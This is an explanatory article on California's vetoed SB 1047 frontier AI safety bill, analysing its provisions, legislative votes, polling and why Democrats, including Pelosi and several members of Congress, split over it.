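# How Democrats split over California's SB 1047

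## What did SB 1047 propose, and what would each kind of split look like?

The California legislature passed SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill would have required companies that build frontier models, the most capable and expensive general-purpose AI models of their time, to guard against catastrophes such as a biological attack or a crippling cyberattack on a power grid.

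Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. Newsom is also a Democrat, as is Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, who opposed the bill along with several other California Democrats in Congress. Democrats held 93 of the legislature's 120 seats at the time, according to CalMatters (2024), a nonprofit news outlet that covers the state capitol. Republicans alone could therefore neither pass nor block the bill.

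In 2023, some people who worked on risks from AI feared the subject would become partisan, with one party for regulation and the other against it. SB 1047 was an early chance to see whether that was happening.

### The final bill

The bill would have regulated developers based on how many arithmetic operations they used to train an AI model and how much that computing cost. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, at the average market price of cloud computing when training began. Fine-tuning an existing model (training it further on additional data) would also have produced a covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have revised the computing thresholds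 every year. The dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation, so the agency could not have extended the bill to cheaper models.

Few companies would have met these conditions. In February 2024, Senator Scott Wiener's office said in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* that a model above the threshold would be substantially more powerful than any system that existed then.

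The danger that developers had to guard against was "critical harm", which covered:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- losses on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does what would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it;
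- other grave harms of comparable severity.

The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a developer whose model repeated a chemistry textbook would not have been in breach.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and tampering, including by sophisticated attackers, and be able to shut it down fully. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves.

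Before training, the developer also had to write a safety and security protocol that set out how it would test for critical harm, which safeguards it would use and when it would shut the model down. The protocol had to be detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to put senior staff in charge of the protocol, review it yearly, publish it with trade secrets and dangerous details blacked out, and show the attorney general (the state's chief legal officer) the full version on request.

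Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model.

"Reasonable care" is a standard from negligence law that means doing what a careful actor would do in the same position. A developer could meet it and still see its model do damage. To judge whether a company had met it, a court would have considered the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the company had followed it, how rigorously the company had investigated the risks, and how the protocol compared with those of rivals with similarly powerful models. Industry practice would therefore have helped determine what counted as reasonable.

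Several provisions were meant to let outsiders see whether companies complied. Under the bill, each developer had to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2026 and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. A chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about any safety incident that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Such incidents could include the theft of a model's weights, the numbers set during training that make the model work. Operators of large computing clusters had to identify customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model.

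The bill also protected whistleblowers. A developer could not stop employees from giving the attorney general or the labor commissioner evidence of a violation or an unreasonable risk, or punish them for doing so. Contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks had the same protection.

The bill gave enforcement mainly to the attorney general, who could sue for damages, court orders and civil penalties. The largest penalties applied only if a violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, they could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and for later violations, 30%. Without such harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general could still ask a court to order compliance.

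The bill would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the thresholds, audit rules and guidance that the Government Operations Agency wrote. The governor would have chosen five members, including one from the AI industry, one from the open-source community and one expert in AI safety. The legislature's leaders would have chosen the other four, and no member could have held a financial interest in a company the board regulated. The bill also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster, ideally at the University of California, to widen access to computing power. CalCompute would have gone ahead only if the legislature funded it in a later budget.

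Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations at a market cost of $250 million. The model crosses both thresholds, so the company needs its protocol, security and shutdown capability in place before training starts. If testing then shows that the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, with instructions ordinary people couldn't otherwise get, the company must add safeguards. If those leave an unreasonable risk, it must withhold the model. If it releases the model, it owes the attorney general a signed statement within 30 days, and an audit every year after that. If a violation leads to deaths, the penalty could reach $25 million for the first violation and $75 million for each later one, plus damages.

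A second company trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but computing has become cheaper and the training costs $80 million. The model is over the computing threshold but under the cost threshold, so the company has no duties as a developer under the act, even if its model does exactly as well on the pathogen test.

### From SB 294 to the veto

In September 2023, Senator Scott Wiener published SB 294, an "intent bill", which sets out what the legislature means to do and is open for comment but cannot yet advance. According to his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, the framework already included safety testing for the largest models, disclosure to the state, liability for foreseeable harm and CalCompute.

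The full bill followed in February 2024 with three sponsors. In California, a sponsor is an outside organisation that promotes a bill, while the legislator who carries it is its author. The sponsors of SB 1047 were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns on catastrophic risk; Encode Justice, a youth organisation concerned with AI; and Economic Security California Action. Fear of catastrophe was not the sponsors' only motive. Economic Security California Action's director, Teri Olle, spoke of holding "Big Tech accountable" in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office.

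CalMatters Digital Democracy's *SB 1047* (2024), a legislative database, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) record most of what happened next.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| April | Two Senate committees hear the bill |
| 21 May | The Senate passes it |
| 18 June and 2 July | Two Assembly committees hear it |
| 19 and 22 August | The last amendments enter the text |
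| 28 August | The Assembly passes the amended bill |
| 29 August | The Senate accepts the Assembly's version |
| 9 September | The bill reaches the governor |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it |
| 30 November | The legislative session ends with no override |

The August amendments, which Wiener made after talks with companies, academics and open-source developers, explain why the Senate voted twice.

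### How a California bill passes, and what a vote reveals

A bill goes through committees in one house, then a vote of that whole house, and then the same process in the other. It ordinarily needs 41 votes in the 80-seat Assembly and 21 in the 40-seat Senate, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*. These are majorities of all seats, however many members turn up. If the second house changes the bill, the first must agree to the changes. The governor can then sign the bill, veto it or let it become law unsigned. He normally has 12 days, but he has longer for the many bills that arrive at the end of the session. Newsom had until 30 September to act on SB 1047, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2024).

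A bill needs a fixed number of ayes to pass, so a legislator who does not vote hurts it as much as one who votes no. The public record does not show whether that legislator opposed the bill, abstained out of courtesy or was absent. In its study of missed votes, CalMatters (2024) found that the legislature enters "No Vote Recorded" both for absent members and for those who are present but decline to vote. It counted 45 bills that died because of missed votes over the two-year session. Bill Essayli, then a Republican assemblyman, told the outlet that he sometimes abstained out of politeness to a bill's author. Liz Ortega, a Democrat, was out for ten days in the last two weeks of the session because of gallbladder surgery.

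Democrats are especially likely to withhold their votes. LAist, reporting on a later session, found that the average Democratic legislator voted "no" fewer than nine times in about 2,200 opportunities. A Democratic "no" on SB 1047 is therefore unusual and needs explaining, while an "aye" reveals much less about what the member thought of AI because Democrats nearly always vote that way.

Two-thirds of each house (54 Assembly members and 27 senators) can override a veto within 60 days, but legislators practically never try. According to the lobbyist Chris Micheli's *Data on California Veto Overrides* (2024), they last overrode the veto of a whole bill in 1979, and their last override of any kind, on a single spending item, was in February 1980. Dan Schnur, who teaches politics at several California universities, told CalMatters that party loyalty and self-protection hold legislators back,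 since a governor who loses an override can retaliate against their other bills. About 90% of the bills that Newsom vetoed in 2024 had passed both houses with two-thirds support.

SB 1047 was not among them. It passed the Senate with 30 votes, enough for an override, but its 48 votes in the Assembly were six short. Democrats held enough seats to supply those six. But the legislature had not overridden a veto in 44 years, so the lack of an attempt is poor evidence that legislators had changed their minds about the bill.

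### Five explanations and what each predicts

**Party.** On this account, Democrats favour regulating AI, Republicans oppose it, and Democrats such as Pelosi and Newsom are exceptions. LegiScan lists four authors for the bill, all Democrats. The account predicts a large party difference (the share of Democrats voting aye minus the share of Republicans voting aye) in the roll calls. It also predicts that voters would divide the same way in polls, and that Democrats in other states would mostly support similar bills. Because Democrats vote aye on almost everything, their support would be weak evidence without a comparison with Republican votes. Similar support for the bill among voters of both parties would count against the account.

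**Safety advocates against industry.** In this split, people who wanted binding rules against catastrophic harm oppose the companies that would have had to obey them, and Democrats divide according to whom they listen to. The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition that urged a no vote, and its *Floor Alert* (2024) called the bill "fundamentally flawed". If this explanation holds, nearly all AI companies and investors should oppose the bill, Democratic opponents should repeat industry's arguments or have close ties to it, and opposition should shrink when a later bill drops what the companies disliked most. Support from AI companies, especially larger ones, would count against this explanation, as would opposition from people with no stake in the industry.

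**State against federal authority.** Some opponents said they objected to California acting alone. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) quotes a letter to Wiener that called for federal policy in place of "a patchwork of state laws". Wiener replied that he would welcome a strong federal law that displaced his own but thought Congress was unlikely to pass one. His bill gave way to federal law wherever the two conflicted. If jurisdiction was the true objection, Democrats in Washington should be more hostile than Democrats in Sacramento. Opponents should also resist state AI laws with quite different content and support comparable duties when someone proposes them in Congress. An opponent who rejected the state bill and then did nothing to support a federal one would fit this explanation badly.

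Democrats may have split over whether to regulate **catastrophic or present harms**. The bill's definition of critical harm did not include discrimination by automated systems, loss of privacy, deepfakes or lost jobs, and Wiener's office conceded at the outset that the bill would not address all of AI's harms. A Democrat could want strict AI regulation and still think this bill addressed the wrong harms. The legislature had roughly 50 AI bills before it that year, so there were many others to support. If this explanation is right, we would expect opponents of SB 1047 to call the dangers it addressed remote or speculative, and to vote for, sign or campaign for bills on deepfakes and discrimination. It would not explain opponents who also fought those bills.

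**Local economic or electoral interest.** Wiener's office said that 35 of the world's top 50 AI companies were in California. Politicians had reasons to be careful if many of those companies were among their constituents or donors, or if their ambitions depended on them. If such interests drove the split, one would expect opposition to concentrate in technology districts and follow campaign money, and positions to shift as elections approached. Geography alone can't explain the split, because Wiener and Pelosi both represented San Francisco and took opposite sides. A veto alone doesn't show an electoral motive either. Before SB 1047 existed, the journalist David Dayen (2023) reported widespread speculation that Newsom was moderating his positions for a presidential run, but he also noted that California governors routinely veto a tenth or more of the bills that reach them. Evidence of electoral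 motive has to be more specific, such as a donor's request, a private remark or a reversal that suited a campaign.

These explanations can overlap. A member of Congress who represents Silicon Valley, takes money from technology companies, prefers federal rules and thinks talk of AI catastrophe is overblown would have four reasons to oppose SB 1047, and the opposition alone would not show which of them mattered. Cases where the explanations predict different positions are more useful for telling them apart: a federal bill with the same duties, a state bill that the companies find acceptable, or an election in which supporting regulation wins votes.

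## Did legislators and voters divide by party?

Party explains much of the support for SB 1047 but less of the opposition. In two of the committees that approved the bill, only Democrats voted aye, and the Republicans did not vote. On the Assembly floor, however, at least six Democrats voted no.

| Vote in 2024 | Ayes–noes | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Appropriations Committee, 16 May | 5–0 | 5 aye | 2 not voting |
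| Full Senate, 21 May | 32–1 | 32 seats | 8 seats, at most 1 no |
| Assembly Privacy Committee, 18 June | 8–0 | 8 aye | 3 not voting |
| Full Assembly, 28 August | 48–16 | 62 seats, at most 48 aye, at least 6 no | 17 seats, at most 10 no |
| Full Senate, 29 August | 30–9 | 31 seats, at most 30 aye | 9 seats |

The limits in the table follow from the totals. For example, sixteen Assembly members voted no and at least six were Democrats, so at most ten were Republicans. One Assembly seat was vacant. The party balance in the Senate changed in August, when Marie Alvarado-Gil left the Democrats for the Republicans.

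### Republicans held back in committee

Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024), an entry in a database of state legislatures, lists the May committee vote by name. The five Democrats (Anna Caballero, Steve Bradford, Aisha Wahab, Josh Becker and Angelique Ashby) voted aye. The entry records two Republicans, Kelly Seyarto and Brian Jones, who led the party in the Senate, as "other".

The June committee vote in the Assembly went the same way. LegiScan's *Roll Call* shows all eight Democrats on the committee voting aye and lists the Republicans Diane Dixon, Josh Hoover and Joe Patterson as "absent". The two databases use different words for a member with no recorded vote.

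Five Republicans could therefore have opposed the bill in these committees, and none did. When the full Senate voted on 21 May, only one senator voted no and seven did not vote, so at most one of the eight Republicans voted against the bill.

On 29 August, nine senators voted no and only one did not vote. There were just two fewer ayes than in May, so most of the new opponents had probably not voted then. The Senate had nine Republicans by August, so the totals fit a party-line vote with one Democrat not voting, though other combinations would give the same totals.

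Wiener softened the bill between the two Senate votes by dropping a proposed state office, the Frontier Model Division, and the threat of perjury charges against developers who made false statements. Opposition in the Senate grew anyway, more likely because of that summer's campaign against the bill than because of the changes to its text.

### Why some reports gave the Assembly vote as 41–9

The Assembly passed the bill 41–9, with exactly the number of ayes it needed, and news reports from that day gave this result. Members can ask to add their votes after the roll has closed, provided the outcome stays the same. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), the official record of the day, lists 14 such additions for SB 1047, seven on each side, which brought the total to 48–16.

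| Late ayes | Late noes |
|---|---|
| David Alvarez | Jasmeet Bains |
| Rebecca Bauer-Kahan | Jacqui Irwin |
| Isaac Bryan | Evan Low |
| Lisa Calderon | Kevin McCarty |
| Brian Maienschein | Jim Patterson |
| Tina McKinnor | Cottie Petrie-Norris |
| Buffy Wicks | Luz Rivas |

All of them were Democrats except Jim Patterson. A report that gave only the 41–9 result therefore left out the most unusual thing about the vote, which was that at least six Democrats voted no.

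Late votes were routine that day, when the Assembly got through well over a hundred bills, and Bauer-Kahan and McCarty added their votes late on most of them. The timing is therefore weak evidence of motive, though a Democrat who waited until the bill had passed could record an objection without being blamed for defeating a colleague's bill, and a supporter who waited might have been reluctant. Bauer-Kahan, Bryan and Wicks had all voted for SB 1047 in committee in June, so their late ayes are no sign of doubt.

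Fifteen members had no recorded vote. Two of them, the Democrats Sabrina Cervantes and Liz Ortega, were on leave because of illness. Ortega had voted for the bill in June, so she probably did not oppose it.

### The Democrats who voted no

Six of the 62 Democrats voted no on SB 1047, at least 24 times as many as would be expected from the rate of Democratic noes that LAist found in a later session. At that rate, the 60 Democrats present would have cast about one no vote for every four bills.

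Of the roughly 150 measures at the start of the California State Assembly's list of late votes that day, SB 1047 was the only one on which more than one Democrat added a no. Seven others drew one each. SB 1211, a bill on building additional homes on residential lots, had a full roll call the same day and drew three Democratic noes, from Tasha Boerner, Al Muratsuchi and Blanca Pacheco. Housing bills often divide Democrats, and SB 1047 divided them more openly than SB 1211 did.

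The Journal prints votes without reasons, but the six Democrats' other votes offer some evidence of their motives. All six voted that day for AB 2602, which limits contracts that let a company replace a performer with a digital copy of their voice or likeness. Five of them (all but Bains, who did not vote) also supported AB 3048, which would have required web browsers and mobile operating systems to offer a setting that tells websites not to sell or share the user's personal data. The same five voted for AB 3061, which would have required the operators of driverless cars to report crashes and other incidents to the state.

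These Democrats therefore did not oppose all technology regulation, or even all regulation that large technology companies would have had to pay for. Their record fits the explanation that Democrats divided over catastrophic and present harms, since these bills dealt with present harms, but it doesn't prove it. A member could have voted the same way because SB 1047 carried larger penalties, because California's AI companies objected to it more strongly, or because they thought Congress should deal with frontier models.

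Irwin's position is the hardest of the six to explain. She voted for SB 1047 in committee in June, then against it on the floor, after Wiener had weakened it. That session she also wrote AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish information about their training data. Legislators sometimes vote a bill out of committee to give its author time to negotiate, then oppose it if the changes don't satisfy them. Irwin's votes don't show whether she did this or whether opponents persuaded her over the summer.

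Two of the others were running for Congress. Low wanted the Silicon Valley seat that Anna Eshoo was leaving, and Rivas wanted Tony Cárdenas's seat in Los Angeles. Eshoo and Cárdenas both opposed the bill. McCarty was running for mayor of Sacramento. Half of the six were therefore seeking another office, which may have influenced their votes. But many of the bill's supporters were also campaigning, and nothing in the voting record links these candidates' votes to donors or endorsements.

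The split did not closely follow geography. Of the six, only Low represented the heart of Silicon Valley. Bains came from Kern County, a farming and oil-producing area, Petrie-Norris from Orange County, and Irwin from the suburbs north-west of Los Angeles. Wicks and Bauer-Kahan, who represented parts of the San Francisco Bay Area, voted for the bill.

### How large was the party difference?

The party difference is the gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans voting aye. One way to calculate it includes only members who voted, and the other counts members who did not vote as withholding support.

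The difference in the Assembly vote is the largest possible if Democrats cast all 48 ayes and Republicans cast all the noes except the six from Democrats.

- **Among those who voted:** 48 of 54 Democrats is 89%, and none of ten Republicans is 0%, so the difference is 89 percentage points.
- **Counting those who did not vote:** 48 of 62 Democrats is 77%, and none of 17 Republicans is 0%, so the difference is 77 points.

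Even a few Republican ayes would have reduced these figures considerably. If two Republicans had voted aye and the same six Democrats had voted no, the difference would have been 72 points among members who voted and 62 points among all members.

The gap may have been larger in the Senate. If no Republican voted aye, the gap on 21 May was 100 points, both among senators who voted and among all senators. But only one Republican would have voted that day, so the figure among voters is weak evidence that the parties were opposed. On 29 August, the gap would have been 97 points among all senators and, if all nine noes were Republican, 100 points among those who voted. In the two committees, the gap was 100 points among all members, but it can't be calculated among voters because no Republican voted.

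At least 14 of the Assembly's 62 Democrats did not vote for the bill, even though a Democrat had written it. Excluding the two who were ill, the number is at least 12. At least seven of the 17 Republicans did not vote no.

### Other bills on the same day

A large party difference means little by itself in a legislature where the parties disagree about many things. This table uses the California State Assembly's full roll calls from 28 August to compare SB 1047 with other bills that the same members voted on that day. It shows each party's votes as ayes, noes and not voting.

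| Bill | Subject | Democrats | Republicans | Difference among voters | Difference counting everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2602 | Digital copies of performers | 59–0–3 | 14–0–3 | 0 | 13 |
| AB 3061 | Reports on driverless cars | 58–0–4 | 7–4–6 | 36 | 52 |
| AB 3048 | Privacy settings in browsers | 57–0–5 | 2–12–3 | 86 | 80 |
| SB 1280 | Refillable propane cylinders | 49–0–13 | 0–16–1 | 100 | 79 |
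| SB 1047 | Frontier AI models | at most 48 aye, at least 6 no | at most 10 no | at most 89 | at most 77 |

Republicans as a group did not object to AI rules. Fourteen Republicans, including Jim Patterson, voted for AB 2602, and none voted against it. Several also added aye votes to other AI bills that day. Megan Dahle, Heath Flora, Josh Hoover, Joe Patterson and Greg Wallis added theirs to SB 942, which requires large providers of generative AI to offer tools for detecting content their systems made. Six Republicans, including Assembly Republican leader James Gallagher, added ayes to SB 892, on standards for the automated decision systems the state buys. Hoover and Joe Patterson supported both bills, although they had withheld their votes on SB 1047 in June.

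Fewer Republicans supported rules that put continuing duties on companies. Twelve opposed AB 3048, a privacy bill unrelated to frontier models, and Republicans split three ways on AB 3061. Gallagher and Bill Essayli also voted against AB 2655, which requires large online platforms to remove or label deceptive AI-made content about elections. Republican opposition to SB 1047 therefore looks like a familiar reluctance to regulate business, and these votes show little sign of a distinct party position on catastrophic risk.

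The Democratic vote on SB 1047 was unusual because at least six Democrats voted no. At least 14 withheld their support in all, but 13 did the same on SB 1280, which required propane cylinders to be refillable or reusable. None of those 13 voted no. Two were the members who were ill, and the other 11 were at work that day but did not vote.

Republicans were also less united on SB 1047 than on the propane bill. Sixteen of the 17 voted against the bill on refillable cylinders, but at most ten voted against SB 1047. If party had been the main division, one would expect both parties to be at least as united on a prominent AI bill as on the propane bill.

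### Was there enough support to override the veto?

In the Senate, the bill received three more votes than an override would require. In the Assembly, it fell six short of the 54 needed. If the six Democrats who cast late no votes had voted aye, it would have reached 54.

Without Republican votes, a veto override would have needed all but eight of the Assembly's 62 Democrats. At least 14 had not supported the bill in August. Ortega's return might have added one vote, but supporters would still have had to persuade colleagues who had declined to back the bill to openly defy a governor from their own party.

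Legislators never tried to override the veto. A vetoed California bill goes back to the house where it began, so the Senate would have had to vote first. LegiScan lists the bill's last recorded step as "Consideration of Governor's veto pending".

The 48 votes are not a reliable count of how many members would have supported an override. Some Democrats may have voted aye because they nearly always do, and might have refused to override Newsom's veto. Others who did not vote in August might have voted if the outcome had depended on them.

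### What voters said

Organisations with a position on SB 1047 paid for the polls on it, and the results varied widely. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours AI regulation, polled Californians three times in July and August 2024. The California Chamber of Commerce, which led the business coalition against the bill, ran a poll too. The Economic Security Project, which is affiliated with one of the bill's sponsors, commissioned a YouGov poll of registered voters across the United States. David Binder Research polled Californians for another sponsor, the Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm.

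| Poll | People asked | What the question emphasised | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July | Californians | Safety tests, and liability for catastrophes | 59% |
| AI Policy Institute, late August | Californians | Safety tests, and liability for catastrophes | 70% |
| David Binder Research | Californians | Safety tests before release | 77% |
| YouGov | US registered voters | SB 1047 | 78% |
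| California Chamber of Commerce | Californians | A new agency, fines for startups, and lost jobs | 28% |

The AI Policy Institute told poll respondents that the bill would require developers of advanced AI to test it for safety, and would make them liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken appropriate precautions. 20% of respondents opposed the bill in July, and 13% did in late August. The institute's question didn't include the cost of compliance or the fear that developers would stop releasing models openly.

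Before asking for an opinion, the Chamber described a new state agency that would decide how companies could develop AI. It said that small startups could face fines of tens of millions of dollars if they did not follow bureaucrats' orders, and that companies might leave California and take jobs with them. Given this description, 46% of respondents opposed the bill and 26% took neither side.

The Chamber's wording was more misleading than the AI Policy Institute's. The final bill did include a board to oversee the rules, but the bill applied only to the most expensive models and costly fine-tunes of them. A company would have had to use $200 million worth of computing to owe even $20 million for a first violation, and few people would call such a company a small startup. The AI Policy Institute's description was accurate but incomplete, because it left out the arguments against the bill.

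Support exceeded opposition by 39 points in the institute's July poll and by 57 points in its late August poll. In the Chamber's poll, which described the bill differently, opposition exceeded support by 18 points. That gap of 57 to 75 points is far too large to be chance, although the polls also differed in their dates and samples.

The Binder result is the weakest evidence of opinion on SB 1047 itself, because asking whether companies should test AI for safety before release is close to asking whether safety is a good thing. A person could say yes and still object to the bill's audits, its penalties or the idea of a single state regulating the industry. YouGov did ask about SB 1047, but most of its respondents lived outside California and could not vote for the state's legislators or governor.

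The overall percentages still suggest that many Republicans agreed when a question described AI safety rules favourably. If Republicans made up a third of YouGov's sample and 90% of everyone else supported the bill, about 54% of Republicans would have had to support it for the total to reach 78%. A similar calculation for California, where about a quarter of registered voters are Republicans, gives 38% Republican support in the Binder poll. These figures are illustrative, and they would be higher if support among Democrats and independents were lower.

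The Chamber's result also suggests that party had a weak influence on voters. Democrats make up nearly half of California's registered voters. If the Chamber's sample was similar, 28% support means that at least about four in ten Democrats did not back a bill that a Democrat had written and a Democratic legislature had passed. They may not have known that it was a Democratic bill.

Most people had probably heard little or nothing about SB 1047 before a pollster described it to them. Political scientists sometimes call answers to such questions "non-attitudes", because people with no settled opinion respond to the wording of the question. One would therefore expect results to swing widely with the wording. Such swings also mean that neither side could fairly claim that Californians had considered the bill and decided for or against it.

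Because the public knew little about the bill, Bains, Irwin and the other Democrats who voted no had little reason to fear that their constituents would punish them, and supporters had little reason to expect a reward. The pressure came from those who already knew the bill well, including companies, researchers, campaigners and other politicians, and they did not divide neatly by party.

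## Why did Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress oppose the bill?

Nine of California's 40 Democrats in the US House of Representatives publicly opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, before the full Assembly had voted on it. Zoe Lofgren, who represented San Jose, wrote to Wiener on 7 August. On 15 August, she and seven colleagues asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. Pelosi published a statement opposing it the next day.

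Members of Congress seldom take sides on state bills. Lofgren told Wiener that she rarely gave the legislature her views on its work. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, a republished San Francisco Chronicle story, called the letter to Newsom "a rare move". Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) names the letter's eight signers, who appear below with Pelosi.

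| Member | Area represented | Position in the House related to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nancy Pelosi | San Francisco | Former Speaker |
| Zoe Lofgren | San Jose | Top Democrat on the Science Committee |
| Anna Eshoo | Palo Alto | Energy and Commerce Committee; AI task force |
| Ro Khanna | Santa Clara | None of these |
| Scott Peters | San Diego | Energy and Commerce Committee |
| Tony Cárdenas | Los Angeles (San Fernando Valley) | Energy and Commerce Committee |
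| Ami Bera | Sacramento suburbs | AI task force |
| Nanette Barragán | Los Angeles (harbour area) | Energy and Commerce Committee |
| Lou Correa | Orange County | None of these |

The other 31 did not necessarily support the bill, but its campaigners seem to have had no prominent elected Democrat outside the legislature to cite. *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi's reply to the nine for the sponsor Encode Justice, cites the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and an opinion poll. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) lists researchers, Hollywood celebrities and Elon Musk as supporters.

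### Were the tests good enough to write into law?

Lofgren's first objection was that the science of AI safety was too young. In her letter to Wiener, she argued that no standard tests could show with confidence whether a model might cause a critical harm (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). The bill would nevertheless make companies follow guidance from industry and from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body for technical standards, and she wrote that much of this guidance did not exist yet.

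Wiener replied on 11 August that NIST had just published a detailed draft on how to manage the misuse of powerful models. The largest developers had also promised the White House, and governments at a summit in Seoul, that they would do this kind of testing. He thought a law that referred to outside guidance could improve as the guidance did, and he argued that legislators would never pass anything if they waited for the standards to settle.

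Gandhi went further and said the bill did not require anyone to follow NIST's guidance. The final text supports him, since developers had to consider such guidance but could decide how to use it. But Lofgren had read a stricter version. In early August the bill still required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk, and Wiener changed this to reasonable care a week after her letter. Developers would struggle to give that assurance without reliable tests, but they could still take reasonable care by running the best tests available and being honest about what those tests miss.

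Part of her objection still applied after the change. A court would have compared developers' protocols, so if every large developer tested badly, it might have judged bad testing reasonable. If one developer was far stricter than the rest, the others could not have known how closely they needed to match it.

Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) returned to the subject on 19 August in a letter to the Assembly's Speaker, Robert Rivas. They thanked Wiener for his amendments but said the bill still lacked an evidentiary basis, because researchers disagreed even about definitions. As an example, they cited a statistical paper that they said had debunked claims about "emergent" abilities in language models. According to the paper, some sudden jumps in ability come from the way researchers score the tests. It does not address whether a model can help someone build a weapon. If abilities do grow smoothly, they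 should be easier to predict, which would help developers who had to test for them.

### Open models and universities

Anyone can download an open model's weights, change them and run the result. In her letter, Lofgren pointed out that small companies use open models they could never afford to train, and warned that large developers would stop releasing them if the law made the original developer liable for what other people later did with them. She also objected to "kill switches", arguing that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could turn off at any time. The month before, a federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, had advised the government to monitor open models for signs of danger but not restrict them yet.

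Wiener answered that she had misread the shutdown rule, which covered only copies in the developer's possession. The bill's text supports his reading. A startup that had downloaded an open model could have kept running it whatever the developer did, while one that rents access over the internet already depends on the developer to keep the model running.

Her point about liability was stronger. Under the August amendments, someone who spent at least $10 million fine-tuning a covered model became responsible for the new version. Gandhi presented this rule as a protection for open-source developers, but it protected them only from responsibility for other people's modifications that cost that much.

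If a company published the weights of a covered model, someone else could spend $50,000 removing its refusals to help with biological weapons without spending enough to become a developer under the bill. If the altered model then contributed to an attack, a court would ask whether the original company had taken reasonable care before publishing weights it knew it could never recall. A cautious lawyer might well advise the company to keep its next model closed.

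The bill did not make developers liable for every misuse, however. A company that had tested properly and used sensible safeguards could have defended itself even after a disaster. According to Roll Call, the House members told Newsom it was unreasonable to expect developers "to completely control what end users do with their products," but the bill did not require that. It would have discouraged open release mainly for dangerous models whose safeguards were easy to remove, and how much that mattered depended on how likely such models were. Lofgren accepted that the danger might one day justify the precaution, but she thought the evidence in 2024 weighed against it.

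Lofgren and Eshoo also argued that someone in another state could post a dangerous modified model online, and Californians could download it. They wanted federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons. They were right that California could do little about an anonymous programmer in another state. But the bill applied to any company that did business in California, wherever its offices were, so it would have covered the developers of the original models. And controls on laboratory equipment would not stop a cyberattack on a power grid, which the bill also counted as a critical harm.

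Pelosi added little argument of her own. Her statement, quoted in The Voice of San Francisco, referred readers to Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had warned that the bill would damage American AI research and business. According to CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce's news service, Li wanted California to encourage open-source development instead. The bill would not have regulated universities, because they did not train models that cost $100 million. It would have hurt them only if companies had stopped publishing model weights, so the argument that the bill would harm universities is the same as the argument that it would harm open models.

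SB 1047 also offered universities CalCompute. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post by a supporter of the bill, traces the idea to Economic Security Project Action, a progressive group that wanted to spread the benefits of AI. Lofgren and Eshoo said they would support CalCompute, though they noted that nobody had settled how to pay for it. They also favoured the bill's whistleblower protections and new public reporting requirement.

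### Speculative harms and present ones

Lofgren wrote that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks". She thought it largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs, all of which she considered better documented. The eight signers of the letter to Newsom made much the same complaint.

Lofgren claimed there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models, citing a paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues on the effects of open models. The paper found too little research to determine how much risk open models added to that from existing technology. This is a good reason for doubt about the models of early 2024, but SB 1047 was written for more powerful models that companies had not yet built. The bill also excluded harm from information that people could reasonably find elsewhere,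 which is close to the comparison with existing technology that the paper recommended.

Wiener rejected the word "existential". He replied that the bill was about pathogens and attacks on infrastructure, and that OpenAI and Anthropic themselves had identified chemical and biological weapons as a possible danger from their models. The bill's definition of critical harm supports his point, because it would have covered a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage, which is far less than a threat to humanity's survival.

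Wiener also told Lofgren that she was judging a state bill by how Congress works. Congress often combines many proposals into one large bill, while California's legislature usually passes them separately. He listed nine other AI bills then before the legislature, including measures on sexual deepfakes, election deepfakes and discrimination by automated decision tools, and said that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 opposed those too. Lofgren was right that SB 1047 ignored most present harms, but the legislature took up such harms in other bills. Newsom signed 17 AI-related bills that year, according to a lawyer quoted in Roll Call.

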